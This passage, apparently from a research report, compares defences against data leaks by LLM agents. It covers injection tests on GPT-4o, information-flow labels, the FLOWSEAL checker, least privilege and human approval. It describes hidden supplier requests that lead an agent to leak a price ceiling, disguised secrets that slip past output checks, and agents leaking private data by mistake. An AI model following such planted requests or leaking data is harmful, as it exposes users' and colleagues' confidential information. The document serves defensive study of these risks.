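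Defences that had to recognise the secret or the attack were less reliable. A check that searched outgoing messages for the secret caught it in every disguise its designers had anticipated, but missed it in every otherwise successful attack that used a different one. A system prompt that forbade passing on the secret "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts on GPT-4o. When Rahman and Kim replaced that clause with a list of specific prohibitions, 48.8% of attempts succeeded. A separate detector flagged all 80 hostile pages and no harmless ones, but its instructions described the very behaviour it had to find.

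The agent in these tests took only one step, so it could not try another route after a refusal. Its secret also had no legitimate use. The purchasing office has a harder problem because some colleagues need to know the ceiling and the supplier would probably be on its list of permitted destinations. Such a list allows or blocks everything sent to an address, whereas labels can let the agent send the supplier a delivery schedule but not the ceiling.

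### Leaks without an attacker

If nobody has planted an instruction, a model that ignores planted instructions is no safer. The running example includes three possible leaks: the supplier's hidden request for the ceiling, an ordinary summary that gives the ceiling to the whole team, and one that mentions the sales manager's stay in hospital. The protections should affect them as follows, provided that the labels are correct:

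| Protection | Hidden request | Ceiling sent to the team | Hospital stay sent to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | Often stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Filter for hostile text | Often stops it | No effect | No effect |
| List of permitted destinations | Stops it only if the supplier is not listed | No effect | No effect |
| Readers' labels, checked before sending | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
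| No access to the memo | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |

Microsoft gives a similar example of an ordinary leak. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about sales but isn't allowed to know the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply draws on both. Only Alex is allowed to read both, so the program won't let the agent send the reply to Marco without approval.

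Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages allows any message if the agent has read only trusted material, even when some recipients aren't allowed to read the content. Costa and colleagues reason that without hostile text in the context, the user presumably wanted the disclosure. This reasoning is reasonable for injection but not for an agent's own mistakes. If the analyst's agent read only the memo and mistakenly posted the ceiling in the team's chat, the policy would let the message through. A policy that always checked whether every recipient was allowed to read the content would stop it, but would also interrupt the analyst whenever the disclosure was deliberate.

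*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLOWSEAL, an access check for cases in which an outsider obtains private information through ordinary-looking requests rather than injected instructions. FLOWSEAL labels each sensitive record with its owner and intercepts every message or shared edit before it leaves. The strict no-write-down rule would stop the agent from writing to any outsider once it had read a protected record. To avoid this, FLOWSEAL passes the relevant records and the proposed message to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". That model never sees the conversation, so the outsider can't address arguments to it.

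FLOWSEAL limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FLOWSEAL, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues prove a version of the no-write-down rule for their system, but the proof doesn't cover mistakes by the checking model. FLOWSEAL also lets the agent send anything to a recipient the owner has marked as trusted, so it would not stop the agent from telling a trusted colleague more than the colleague needed to know.

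None of these checks would catch a leak of the hospital stay unless somebody had labelled it as sensitive, because everyone in the company is allowed to open the supplier's file.

### Least privilege and human approval

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its current task requires. The agent doesn't need the memo for every task, even though the analyst is allowed to read it. If the analyst asks for an update on delivery terms, the program can give the agent the supplier's file but not the memo. For a summary meant for the whole team, it could give the agent only the documents that every team member may read. The summary would be slightly shorter, but the agent couldn't leak the ceiling because it wouldn't have access to it.

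Restricting tools also helps. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that chose the tools it needed before reading any outside text and couldn't use the others. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20 without any labels or policy checks. However, a task that involves sending email still leaves the attacker an email tool to exploit.

Access can also be limited in time. In Odersky and colleagues' design, the agent opens a folder for one block of code and loses access when that block ends. If the agent later reads a planted instruction, it can't use the earlier permission to follow that instruction.

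When the rules don't settle a case, the program can prompt a person to decide. This is the natural way to handle the delivery date that appears in the restricted memo but is already public. The label forbids sending the date to the team, but the analyst can see at once that sending it would do no harm.

Asking users to approve everything is unlikely to work. Microsoft argues that routine approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant, Odersky and colleagues say that users tend to ignore such prompts, and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue". This is plausible, but none of the three sources measures how attention declines as the number of requests grows. Kao and colleagues' study also gives some reason to doubt human review, because 15 participants missed every planted instruction.

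Labels could reduce the number of approval requests. Suppose the analyst's agent sends 200 emails a week, and four would reveal something to a person who couldn't already read it. The program could send the other 196 without asking. For those four, it could name the document and the new recipient, as Microsoft proposes, so the analyst would have a specific question to answer. Researchers could test this by planting a few improper emails among the routine ones and counting how many the analyst approves under each system.
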